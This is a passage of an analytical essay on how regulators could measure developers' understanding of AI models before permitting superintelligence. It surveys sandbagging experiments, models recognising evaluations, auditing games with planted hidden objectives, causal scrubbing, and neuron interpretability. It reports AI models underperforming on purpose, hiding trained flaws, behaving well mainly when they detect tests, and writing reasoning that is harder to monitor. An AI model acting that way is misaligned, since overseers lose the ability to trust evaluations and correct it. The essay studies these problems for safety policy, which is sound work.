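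Newer models also came out during and after the trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in its last week. By the time the results appeared six months later, Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 4.6. On METR's software tasks, that model had a time horizon about seven times as long as that of Claude Opus 4, the strongest Anthropic model available when the trial began. We can't infer from software tasks how much more the newer model would help with biology, but the trial could not show that it was safe.

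Anthropic switched on its stronger safeguards in May 2025, a month before the trial started, rather than wait for the trial's results. That worked as a way of running one company. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and it admits that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for doing so.

### What if the model isn't trying?

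All these tests assume that the model does its best. A model that could tell when it was being tested might behave differently than it does in real use. One that had something to lose from a high score might get answers wrong on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

Models are fairly good at recognising tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed several models a mixture of test material and real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and people scored 92 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often.

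Models have also deliberately underperformed on tests, or "sandbagged", when researchers gave them a reason to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues let models discover that a high score in arithmetic would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99 percent to 34 percent. This shows that a model can sandbag, but the situation was artificial, so it doesn't show that models often do.

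The standard reply is that developers can train the model on the task itself, which strengthens whatever produces correct answers. A model that already has the skill needs only a small adjustment to start using it, so hiding the skill should become hard after very little training.

Experiments mostly support the view that a little training can reveal abilities a model hides in tests. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore full performance without the password. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team build models that underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them. Training on a single correct example restored the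 hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose. A developer can still apply a capability threshold in that case, since doing so mainly requires knowing what the model can do.

In both experiments, though, researchers had planted the underperformance themselves and had good examples to train on. Greenblatt and colleagues expect the method to be less reliable without such examples, as when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of anyone who could demonstrate it. Developers can instead reward the model whenever it succeeds, but if it never makes a serious attempt, there are no successes to reward. Nobody should be writing examples for weapons tasks, so testers have to train the model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and again guess how much of the training carries over to weapons.

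## How could sufficient understanding be measured?

If a rule lets developers build only what they understand, someone has to test their understanding. In March 2023, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed such a test in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. It would evaluate the developer rather than the model, by requiring the developer to explain what sort of model training produced and why.

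Hubinger thought behavioural tests could work for capabilities, because training a model on a task pushes it to reveal what it can do. Training doesn't similarly expose a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because that model already scores well. An inspector looking for deception has to catch a capable model that is actively hiding it. Hubinger suspected that detecting deception could be harder than finding a training process that never produces deceptive models.

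He also worried that if regulators settled on behavioural testing and a pass came to mean "safe", companies might never do the harder work of preventing deception. He thought a demand for understanding might win wide support, because people expect it in other industries.

He set out what such a test would need:

- It should accept any way of reaching understanding, because methods will change and a neutral test is easier to agree on. Studying a model's internal computation would be one way, and a good account of why the training was safe would be another.
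- It should demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures.
- Ideally, it should demand more as models become more capable.
- It should cover the worst case rather than the average, and not just a narrow set of inputs. (Hubinger added this in the discussion below his post.)

Hubinger admitted that no test for sufficient understanding existed. He found it "very unclear what it would look like" to prove that you understand a model, and he could not point to a clear example of anyone understanding one well enough. He considered three existing techniques as starting points and found them all insufficient.

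### Causal scrubbing

An explanation of how a network does a task usually implies that much of the network's activity is irrelevant to it. *Causal Scrubbing*, a method that the AI safety group Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping out the activity it implies is irrelevant and checking whether the network still performs the task.

For example, a small network might take three numbers and output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C does nothing useful. The tester runs the network on 5, 6 and 7. If the explanation is right, the tester can replace A's activity with its activity on 8, 0 and 4 without changing the output, because 8 is also greater than 3. C's activity can come from any input. The tester makes as many of these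 swaps as possible at once. Redwood Research takes the replacements from real inputs because setting activity to zero can disrupt a network in ways unrelated to the explanation.

The score depends on the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. The tester needs the original loss, the "scrubbed" loss after the swaps, and an "ablated" loss after breaking the link between the input and the answer altogether:

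> recovered share = (ablated loss − scrubbed loss) / (ablated loss − original loss)

If the original loss is 2.0, the ablated loss 5.0 and the scrubbed loss 2.6, the recovered share is 2.4/3.0, or 80 percent.

Researchers can use the score to improve an explanation. Redwood Research's first account of how a tiny language model continues repeated text scored only 35 percent. After the researchers revised the account to let information flow along several more paths, it scored 86 percent.

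But an explanation that teaches nothing can score higher than either. If a developer claims that every part of the network matters, that claim permits no swaps, so the scrubbed loss stays at 2.0 and the recovered share is 3.0/3.0, or 100 percent. Hubinger's main objection was that causal scrubbing checks that the named parts are sufficient for the behaviour, but not that they are necessary.

An explanation that names the whole network as responsible for a behaviour would pass a test that removes the named parts and checks whether the behaviour disappears. It would even score perfectly on both formulas in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which measure whether the named parts preserve the behaviour on their own and whether removing them destroys it. A stricter test, which *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) calls "minimality", requires every named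 part to be necessary.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, offers another fix. Its score is the share of the effect of removing the named parts that falls on the behaviour in question. If the removal damages ten behaviours equally, the score is only 10 percent, so an explanation that names every part scores badly.

Redwood Research also experimented with penalties for large explanations, but somebody has to set the penalty, and its size can change which explanation scores higher. Suppose the explanation that recovered 80 percent names a tenth of the network, and the penalty is proportional to how much of the network an explanation names. If the penalty for naming the whole network is 50 points, the smaller explanation scores 75, while "everything matters", which recovers 100 percent, scores 50. If that penalty is only 10 points,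 the smaller explanation scores 79 and "everything matters" scores 90.

An explanation can also score too well because it leaves something out. Some networks combine a rule of thumb with a second mechanism that partly suppresses it. On inputs where the rule works, the second mechanism only interferes, so an explanation that omits it scores higher than it should. Redwood Research proposes letting an opponent add omitted details to the explanation and look for any that change the score.

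None of this deals with rare disasters, because the score is an average. Suppose a model sabotages one task in a million and an explanation misses the mechanism responsible. If the omission changes the loss on that task by 10 points, it changes the average loss by 0.00001 and the recovered share by about 0.0003 percentage points. Hubinger thought testing on all the training data would help but was not sure it would be enough.

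Causal scrubbing also can't separate two features that always occur together in the test data. If safety testers always write in formal English, the hypotheses "the model is careful in formal conversations" and "the model is careful during tests" get the same score, even though the difference between them could be vital for safety.

A developer that chooses its own version of the test has another way to raise its score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define a test of this type, including how finely to divide the network and what to replace the removed activity with. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were much easier to get with one common replacement method than with another, but that the easier method led to less satisfying explanations. It also reports that even part of causal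 scrubbing's test was much harder to satisfy.

There is no agreed pass mark either. A few months after the method came out, one of its inventors wrote of the scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." This researcher would have taken a score of 95 percent to suggest that an explanation was basically correct, but couldn't tell whether explanations with scores like 20 or 50 percent lacked some details or were too incomplete to be useful. One proposal in the same discussion was to judge explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail.

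### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can count successes. Human teams can't play the same game again once they have heard the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) solved this by using an AI agent as the investigator.

The researchers trained 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 flaws, such as a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each flaw in two ways and used two methods to train the models not to confess. The investigator could question a model and use one set of extra tools, and then had ten guesses at the flaw. Another AI judged whether any guess was right. The investigator made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

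Suppose a team finds every flaw. Let p be the chance that its methods miss a flaw, and n the number of independent flaws. The chance of a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a perfect result would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) Finding 30 flaws out of 30 would therefore still be consistent with the team missing one flaw in ten on average. To lower the bound to 1 percent, the team would have to find 300 flaws in a row, and a bound of 0.1 percent would take 3,000.

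In practice, perfect results come from much smaller samples. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives such as promoting a made-up dessert brand, and their method ranked the right internal feature first in all six runs. If those runs were independent, they would show with 95 percent confidence only that the method's failure rate is below 39 percent. The failure rate could be higher still, because three runs on each of two model families are not six independent tests.

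The same problem would affect a perfect score on AuditBench. Fifty-six independent successes would put an upper bound of about 5 percent on the failure rate, but the benchmark has only 14 different flaws. Counting each flaw once raises the bound to 19 percent. Even those 14 results may not be independent, because all the models in the main experiments started from the same base model.

False alarms matter too, because an investigator who accuses every model will never miss a flawed one. Taylor and colleagues therefore included models without the flaw as decoys in their game, but they warned that ten models and one investigating team were too few to support statistical guarantees.

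### Are planted flaws like natural ones?

The statistics apply only to flaws like the planted ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly retraining a finished model on a narrow set of examples, which can leave obvious traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that looks for words whose probabilities changed during retraining. The paper tested it on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training scores answers, and then to hide those beliefs. The words that stood out included "chocolate", and one of the planted beliefs was that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate.

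A natural flaw may not leave such a clue. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out that a planted quirk often shows up as a concept that appears nowhere in the user's prompt. The natural behaviours they studied usually came from something in the prompt, so the cause didn't look out of place. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that a flaw may be spread more widely through the network if it develops gradually in ordinary training.

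The way researchers plant a flaw also changes how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the same 14 flaws were used for each type of model, but the investigator's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51 percent on the easiest type and 22 percent on the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports similarly large differences for interpretability tools in most of the cases it covers. A planted flaw could also be harder to find than a natural one, since the team that plants it can train the model to hide it.

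Researchers could at least check how realistic their test models are. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a test model should reliably show the intended flaw, keep its general abilities, and otherwise write and process information much as the original model does. Two of the earlier projects it reviews reported only whether the flaw was present.

These differences affect how reassuring an audit can be. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its model has a hidden flaw, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If an audit that misses 10 percent of flaws finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 2.4 percent. If the audit misses half of all natural flaws, the chance falls only to 11 percent.

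Hubinger's more basic objection was that auditing games show how good a set of tools is across many models, but not how well a developer understands the model it wants to release. Results from AuditBench support this. The most successful tools let investigators give a model many varied openings and study what it wrote, without looking inside it. They raised the success rate from 36 percent with ordinary questioning to as much as 58 percent. An investigator can therefore win the game by finding what is wrong with a model, without learning how the model works or why training produced the flaw.

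### Predicting what a model will do

A developer could also show its understanding by predicting how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much an explanation helps:

> usefulness = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If people predict a model's answers correctly 60 percent of the time without an explanation and 75 percent of the time with one, the explanation improves their accuracy by 15 percentage points. The unaided score is a necessary baseline because some behaviour is easy to guess.

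Karvonen and colleagues built a test like this from mistakes and oddities that models produce naturally. In one case, a model misread a line of code that picks a random number. The line called its two inputs "max" and "min", but the code added them in a way that gave a different range from the one those names suggest. The model got the range wrong in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 when the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

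An AI predictor then judged whether each of many such edits would change a model's behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was 15 points or less. Some predictors saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools for reading the model's internal activity. The tools did not improve the predictions.

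This gives some support to people who think prediction is enough without knowing the mechanism. Whether a model will betray its users is a question about its behaviour, after all. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models on the results of earlier edits. The models became better at predicting their own responses, even to conversations from a different source, without anyone having to work out what was happening inside them. Hubinger's own first requirement, that any route to understanding should count, also makes it hard to insist on one particular kind of explanation.

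Hubinger thought a developer could pass a prediction test without understanding anything about the model. The developer could train a second, similar model and observe its behaviour. If the first model would act against its developers only when it could succeed, the second might behave just as well in every safe test, and the developer would confidently predict good behaviour. A model could even behave well until it received an input that testers can't produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor.

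The comparison with aspirin fails because doctors could give the drug to patients much like those who would take it later, and could stop if it did harm. Developers of a superhuman system would need some reason to think that a good record on safe inputs carries over to dangerous ones, and understanding how the system works might provide one. For instance, researchers who found that a model behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested would know not to trust its record.

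Researchers also have to check mechanistic explanations on inputs they can try, so relying on mechanisms doesn't entirely avoid the difficulty. Karvonen and colleagues note that interpretability tools are most valuable when nothing else can check the answer, so their failure on questions that researchers can check is a bad sign. Prediction alone seems good enough for behaviour that developers can sample widely and correct after a mistake, but it is a weak basis for permission to build the first superhuman system.

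### Benchmarks and other tests

Interpretability researchers have begun to standardise their own tests, and Barez and colleagues describe several of these benchmarks. MIB tests whether a method can find the parts of a network that cause a behaviour. RAVEL tests whether it can locate where the network represents a given concept, and AxBench tests whether it can steer the model towards a given concept. SAEBench covers sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features.

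The survey recommends judging a method on five points:

- whether it assigns importance to the right parts;
- how much of the behaviour it explains;
- whether the result survives small changes, such as a different random starting point;
- whether the named parts really cause the behaviour;
- whether the explanation helps people.

These are good standards for research, but, like auditing games, they mostly compare tools. A tool could score highest on every benchmark and still miss the one mechanism that makes a particular model dangerous. Barez and colleagues also concede that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis.

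A poorly designed benchmark for explanations may not test them at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts that can let an automatic grader score well without using the explanation it is supposed to judge. One check in the paper is to train the same grader with the explanation left blank. If the results hardly change, the benchmark isn't testing the explanation.

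Hubinger offered two further ideas in the discussion of his post. One was to ask a developer to remove an unwanted behaviour only by taking data out of the training set. Success would be some evidence that the developer knew what the model had learned from which data. But carrying out the test literally would require retraining the model, which Hubinger accepted was too expensive, and he wasn't sure what a pass would show.

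The other was to require developers to explain every failure after it happened. If progress was slow enough, a record of explaining all past failures might show enough understanding to prevent a catastrophic one, but it would have to do so before the first failure that people could not survive. Explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many plausible stories can fit any behaviour once it is known. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want interpretability claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A regulator could apply this standard by requiring the developer to use its explanation to predict the next failure.

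### What would a pass be worth?

| Measure | Does a pass imply safety? | Does it cover the worst case? | How could a developer game it? | Does it carry to stronger models? | Is there a principled pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal scrubbing** | No, a well-explained model can be dangerous | No, it averages over chosen data | Name too many parts, or choose an easy version | No, each model needs a new explanation | No |
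| **Auditing games** | No, natural flaws may differ | Only if the planted flaws do | Practise on familiar flaws | Uncertain, since stronger models may hide flaws better | Partly, from a tolerable miss rate |
| **Advance prediction** | No, dangerous situations remain untested | No | Train a similar model, or pick easy cases | Uncertain, and testers must repeat it | Only for cases like those tested |
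| **Benchmarks** | No, they rate tools | Rarely | Tune tools to the test | Uncertain | No |
| **Removing training data** | No, it shows control over one behaviour | No | Choose a behaviour with an obvious source | Uncertain, and very expensive | No |
| **Explaining past failures** | No, the next failure may be new | No, the worst failure may come first | Invent a plausible story afterwards | Only if new failures resemble old ones | No |

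Under an absolute rule, these tests are more useful for refusing permission than for granting it, because passing is much weaker evidence than failing. If a developer repeatedly fails to find flaws that outsiders planted, or can't predict how small changes to a prompt will affect its model, a regulator has good reason to doubt that the developer understands the model.

Outside examiners could make the test harder to game by planting flaws of many kinds with several training methods, mixing in clean models, and keeping the details secret until the developer had submitted its answers. A government willing to accept one missed flaw in 100 could ask for about 300 independent successes in a row. Those successes would cover only the kinds of flaw the examiners had planted. For any other kind, the developer would still need an argument based on how its model works, and none of these measures provides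 a pass mark for that argument.

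## How well are today's models understood?

Researchers have not agreed on how well a model must be understood, but they have tried their tools on many models, including some that companies were about to release. They can sometimes work out why a model did a particular thing. Nobody can yet explain a whole frontier model, and researchers disagree about how far off that is.

### Finding a planted objective

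In early 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scores answers during training, and to avoid revealing this. Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and failed to find it, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25*, a digest of that month's research.

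In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reported that some of the successful teams had used interpretability tools productively. The training data probably helped them at least as much. Researchers who already knew the answer compared eight techniques and found that analysing the data and analysing the model's internal features with a sparse autoencoder worked best. The objective was also easier to trace than a natural flaw might be, because Anthropic had taught it to the model through documents written for the purpose.

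Outsiders may still have a chance despite the fourth team's failure. One promising technique in the later comparison was to have the model speak as a different character, who would know the same things but have less reason to hide them.

Some later methods don't need the training data. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours from the weights alone. But the method needs a clean original, and a developer may not have one if a flaw emerged gradually in ordinary training.

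### Looking inside a model before release

Anthropic used interpretability in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released in September 2025. The model behaved well in tests for misalignment, but it often wrote that the situation looked like a test. Researchers weakened the internal patterns associated with recognising a test and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved more often in some of them, according to its system card, the safety report published with the model. This suggests that its good behaviour depended at least partly on recognising the tests. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that this work influenced his thinking.

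For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic had a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that earlier tools had taught researchers a great deal but still produced complicated output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how the new one works:

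1. A copy of the model receives a snapshot of the original's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, and writes a description of it.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

The description therefore has to carry information about the numbers, but training doesn't directly reward it for being accurate or even readable. The first copy could add a plausible detail with no basis in the original, or the two copies could come to rely on wording that misleads a human reader. So Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings about Claude Opus 4.6 with other methods.

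In one test, the model learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him, gave ethical reasons and never mentioned that the story might be a test. But the tool's translation of the model's activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context", according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. In ten of 16 evaluations, the tool found signs of test recognition more than 5 percent of the time. The model hardly ever mentioned a test in most of them.

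These results made the model's good behaviour less reassuring, but they didn't show that it would have blackmailed anyone outside a test. Anthropic released both models. The tools helped the company judge how far to trust its other tests, but there is no agreed figure for how much hidden recognition of tests is too much.

AI agents that used the tool also beat the baselines on an automated benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, and they could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

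Companies need tools like this partly because they are losing an easier source of evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but AISI reported in December 2026 that this reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what models are doing. Lindsey (2026) points out in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

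### Amodei's aim for 2027

In his 2025 essay, Amodei gave Anthropic the goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He expected interpretability to become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, much as MRI scans are used in medicine, but he worried that very powerful systems might arrive before then.

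Progress towards detecting "most" problems is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can instead plant flaws and count how many are found. The best success rate on AuditBench is 58 percent, which is more than half of the flaws but hardly reliable, and it came from questioning models rather than looking inside them.

Anthropic's own researchers also report progress short of the goal. In the December 2026 update for the company's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic has almost certainly missed its target if "by 2027" means before the year begins, and has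 about 13 months left if it means before the year ends.

Earlier work suggests why a complete account is so difficult. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model from 2024, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the researchers had found at most about 3 percent of the model's concepts. They had also begun to trace "circuits", which are groups of features that work together. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. In 2025, this tracing gave researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

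Anthropic's team has moved away from trying to explain models completely and concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. This includes investigating real incidents in which models attacked computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would give up ambitious reverse-engineering and try to solve practical problems directly.

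These decisions are evidence against a complete theory arriving soon, but weaker evidence that such a theory is impossible. A company that expects much stronger models next year has good reason to prefer a tool it can use by then. If governments delayed superintelligence for decades, researchers would have more reason to return to the slower work of developing a complete theory.

### Are neural networks readable after all?

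While these teams turned to practical work, other researchers were arguing that networks are far easier to interpret than most of the field had thought. The dispute is about neurons, small units in a network that each produce a single number. A neuron "fires" when that number is far from zero.

In an early image model, one neuron fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers took such cases as evidence of "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. They built sparse autoencoders largely to separate these concepts.

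Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread this evidence, including some that he had helped to publish. On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. In language models, he describes neurons that grow related offshoots during training, such as one that first fired on the letters "iy", then on "diy" and finally on "do it yourself". Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimated that:

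- about 90 percent of neuron "poles" have one main job (a neuron has two poles, because they count its positive and negative output separately);
- about 7 percent have two related jobs;
- about 2 to 4 percent have no known explanation yet.

In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI judged only 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns against treating the rise from 1.7 to 90 percent as a like-for-like improvement. The two figures come from different models and different standards. GPT-2 XL, the older model from the 2023 project, allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 percent of 500 randomly sampled neurons from that model.

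With 500 neurons, the margin of error from sampling is only about four percentage points, and the definition of "one main meaning" could easily make a bigger difference. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Nanda thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and doesn't think the essay significantly changes the overall picture of interpretability. Cammarata accepts that the exact percentage depends on where researchers set the cutoff and whether they count weak firing.

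The question becomes less subjective if researchers look at what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than at everything that makes it fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote as part of work for Anthropic's fellowship programme. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

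They also studied how models recall facts, and usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be interpretable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* had already reported that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which removes one reason to prefer the autoencoders.

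Cammarata's colleagues then tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict the neurons' behavior. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents experiment on neurons in a newer Qwen model and write a short description of each. Using only a description, another AI could distinguish, with 95 percent accuracy, passages that made the neuron fire from random text. Some passages written with the help of the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, or fragments of text.

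The second result is impressive, because a vague description would be little help in producing such an extreme reaction. Accuracy of 95 percent is less useful for monitoring than it sounds. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in every 1,000, and the description is wrong about 5 percent of the passages in which it fires and 5 percent of those in which it doesn't. In 100,000 passages, the description would correctly predict 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also raise almost 5,000 false alarms. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons do have several unrelated meanings.

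Together, these results make it hard to argue that most neurons are impossible to interpret. The evidence for the 90 percent figure is much weaker.

### From neurons to a whole model

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a model could still have a dangerous plan that nobody had noticed. In Nanda's example, a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which form about 47 billion possible pairs. Researchers can avoid checking every pair by following the connections that affect a particular answer, but then they learn only about the answers they have thought to examine.

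Cammarata is more optimistic about understanding whole models. He thinks each explained neuron limits the possible explanations for the neurons connected to it, so the work gets easier as it goes on. On this view, deception is probably built from smaller parts that researchers would understand only in context, so they shouldn't start by searching for a single "deception" neuron. This is a plausible reason to expect faster progress, though he calls it highly speculative to think this might be most of what the field needs.

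Larger models also give researchers more to explain. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8 percent of the neuron activity they tested increased one model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 38 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

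If 3 percent of those neurons had no explanation, that would be about 420 neurons per token in the smallest model and 8,600 in the largest. Most of them might do nothing important, but an inspector would have to check.

But a partial explanation can be enough to refute a claim of safety. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and looking at the neurons helped to show how. A developer who had relied on such a method would have been wrong to claim that the knowledge was gone, and researchers could discover this without understanding the rest of the model.

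### Which conditions could a developer meet today?

A developer could already meet a rule requiring it to examine a model's internal activity before release and publish the results. In 2025, Amodei asked for a similar law that would make companies disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. He opposed requiring the tests themselves because it wasn't clear what a law should ask companies to do.

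Some developers could also pass a lenient auditing game. Three of the four teams in Anthropic's 2025 exercise found the planted objective, and a regulator could set a similar task with full access to the weights and data. Developers are far from meeting the stricter standard of about 300 successes in a row. An investigator who finds 58 percent of flaws has about a 0.4 percent chance of finding even ten in a row.

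None of the release conditions for superintelligence is close to being met. Auditing games can measure the miss rate for planted flaws, but not the probability of losing control of a superhuman system, and descriptions of neurons are not a mathematical proof of safety. Scientists could hardly agree that they know how to control a superintelligence when Anthropic's team won't rely on its best tools as the main defence for current models.

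A theory of minds and goals is also a long way off. Researchers can explain some of a model's choices, but tools for looking inside models didn't improve predictions in tests by Karvonen and colleagues. Anthropic once strengthened a model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, but nobody knows how to use such a change to give a model a goal that it would keep as it became more capable.

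## How would anyone recognise a system that an absolute rule forbids?

Nobody is close to meeting any of the release conditions, so for now an absolute rule would forbid every superhuman system. Regulators would still have to identify those systems, preferably before a developer trains one. Capability tests come too late for that, and they give only a lower bound on what a model can do. An absolute rule therefore also needs a measurement, either of ability or of something easier to count.

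### What the American ban would do

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed their definition of superintelligence in the three weeks before they introduced the bill. In early September 2026, Sanders and Casar proposed to ban any AI system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

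The bill they introduced on 23 September is narrower. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it covers any system that either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives overthrowing the federal government as an example of the second criterion.

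The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying such a system. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more arithmetic operations to train. That pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, with no scientific discovery required. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need to obtain a charter from the department, submit plans before development, and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

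A board of experts would advise the department, which would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage. The department would supervise the removal of some of these capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The duty to destroy a superintelligence makes sense only if somebody might build one and recognise it afterwards.

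Individuals who broke or tried to evade the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. With penalties this severe, an engineer needs to know in advance whether a project is legal.

The bill had no number on the day Sanders and Casar unveiled it. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make it a top priority if the party won the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Democrats won both houses and took control in January 2027. But unfinished bills expire when a Congress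 ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to introduce theirs again. They would then need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

### Do today's models already count?

AI systems have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics this year. They are much less impressive on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of the next models in its comparison. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

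A single system that could do both would still be far from superintelligent in the sense used in the Statement on Superintelligence, which describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The system would fall short of a professional on more than half of its projects.

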